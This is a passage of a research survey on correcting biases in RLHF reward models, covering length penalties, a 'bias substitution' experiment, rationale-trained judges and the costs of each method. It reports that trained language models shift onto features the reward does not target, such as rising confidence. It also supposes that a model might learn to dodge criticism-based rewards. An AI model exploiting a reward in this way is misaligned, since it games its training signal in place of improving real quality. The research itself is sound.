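
Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In May 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution* demonstrated this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the same Skywork Llama reward model. The experiment subtracted a length penalty from the reward,

$$R'(x, y) = R(x, y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens in } y}{100}$$

and trained with $\lambda$ at 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each.

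| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 = chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, and flattery didn't change significantly. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage.

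A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose length and confidence both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.4 in the language model's answers, because hedges take up words. If the reward gives them weights $w_L$ and $w_C$, and both features follow a normal distribution, training shifts their averages by

$$\Delta_{\text{length}} = \frac{w_L - 0.4\,w_C}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{confidence}} = \frac{w_C - 0.4\,w_L}{\beta}$$

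where $\beta$ is the strength of the term that keeps the language model close to its starting point. With both weights at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 1, each average rises by 0.3. Setting the weight on length to zero removes the length bias from the reward, but confidence now rises by 0.5. The preference for long answers had been holding confidence back. With a length penalty ($w_L$ = −0.5), confidence rises by 0.7.

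The experiment suggests that length penalties can do harm, but it did not test every correction. At the strongest setting, 100 extra tokens lowered the reward by 8 points, even though this reward model already gave padded answers lower scores. Counterfactual pairs might do less harm. The drop in TriviaQA accuracy may also have come directly from brevity, since a shorter answer is less likely to include the fact the question asks for.

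The paper also proves, more generally, that tests on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction succeeded, overshot or moved the bias to another feature, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test data the same, and shows that the outcome can still change with the language model that trains on the reward. To distinguish these outcomes, developers have to examine the answers a language model produces under the corrected reward, and measure features other than the one they corrected.

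Of the 30 studies of bias correction in the paper's survey, none reports enough to rule out substitution. In five of them, quality fell in at least one setting, and for two of those five the drop appeared in the paper's own retests. One retest used the local regression on length that had reversed FsfairX's bias. Across five reward models, it cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.32 to 0.04 when all prompts were pooled. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models ended up favouring shorter ones, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

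### Whether explanations avoid these failures

In principle, explanations have the advantage of countering length, formatting and confidence biases at once, because a reason such as "the second answer adds the numbers wrongly" identifies what should count. Apart from data curation, the corrections described here each target particular features, so a model can come to rely instead on a feature they don't target. For example, ReCouPLe and the edit by Fein and colleagues both split a network's activations along a direction, but ReCouPLe trains the preference on the part that matches the stated reason, while the edit removes the part that matches a known bias.

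Unlike ReCouPLe, the text methods don't penalise preferences that come from outside the stated reason, so confidence can still sway a judge's verdict. The reasons can also give a language model something new to exploit. If training rewards specific criticism, for instance, the model might learn to write answers with nothing specific to criticise.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether rationale supervision prevents bias substitution. That would require training language models with matched rewards, with and without rationales, and measuring both accuracy and several surface features of their answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* states its theory broadly enough to cover generative judges, but its training experiment uses a scalar reward model. The RM-NLHF study measured the length of the trained model's answers, which can't show whether a bias toward another feature replaced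 the length bias.

Over-correction has been studied slightly more, and explanations don't seem to prevent it. After Zhou and colleagues trained their generative judge on bias-aware data, adding an attractive feature to the worse answer made the judge more accurate, much as it did their scalar model. Adding rationales to DPO also cut answers on Orca to less than half the length of the preferred answers, although that may reflect imitation of short texts more than a change in the reward.

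### What each method costs

The one-off costs overlap, but the costs of using the finished reward models are very different.

| Method | One-off work | Extra work per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual pairs (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | 500–1,000 rewrites per feature, then fine-tuning | None |
| Counterfactual pairs (Kim and colleagues) | About 945,000 rewrites for 50,000 pairs, then fine-tuning | None |
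| Curated data (*Skywork-Reward-V2*) | Eight rounds of labelling, then filtering tens of millions of pairs | None |
| Prompt-dependent length (Bu and colleagues) | Training with extra outputs | 0.75% more time |
| Internal edit (Fein and colleagues) | A few hundred contrasting answers | One projection |
| Judge that explains itself | Rationales for the training pairs | Generating a rationale |

Human rationales cost the most per pair. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid $1.00 for each comparison with a brief written justification. At that price, three justifications per pair would cost $3,000 for 1,000 pairs and $150,000 for 50,000 pairs. A developer who already pays for labels would pay only for the extra writing time. Rationales from a language model are much cheaper, and one per pair takes fewer generations than the about 19 rewrites per pair that Kim and colleagues used.

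The larger difference comes afterwards, in the time needed to judge comparisons. At the speeds Jiao and colleagues measured, a million comparisons would take about 2,600 hours with their 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge and 4 hours with a scalar model of similar size. Running many machines in parallel would shorten both times.

This extra computation comes from writing reasons at judging time, which training on rationales doesn't require. A scalar reward model could learn from rationales through an added loss and then run as fast as any other. It would have to outperform a label-only model already improved by a thousand counterfactual pairs or a single projection.
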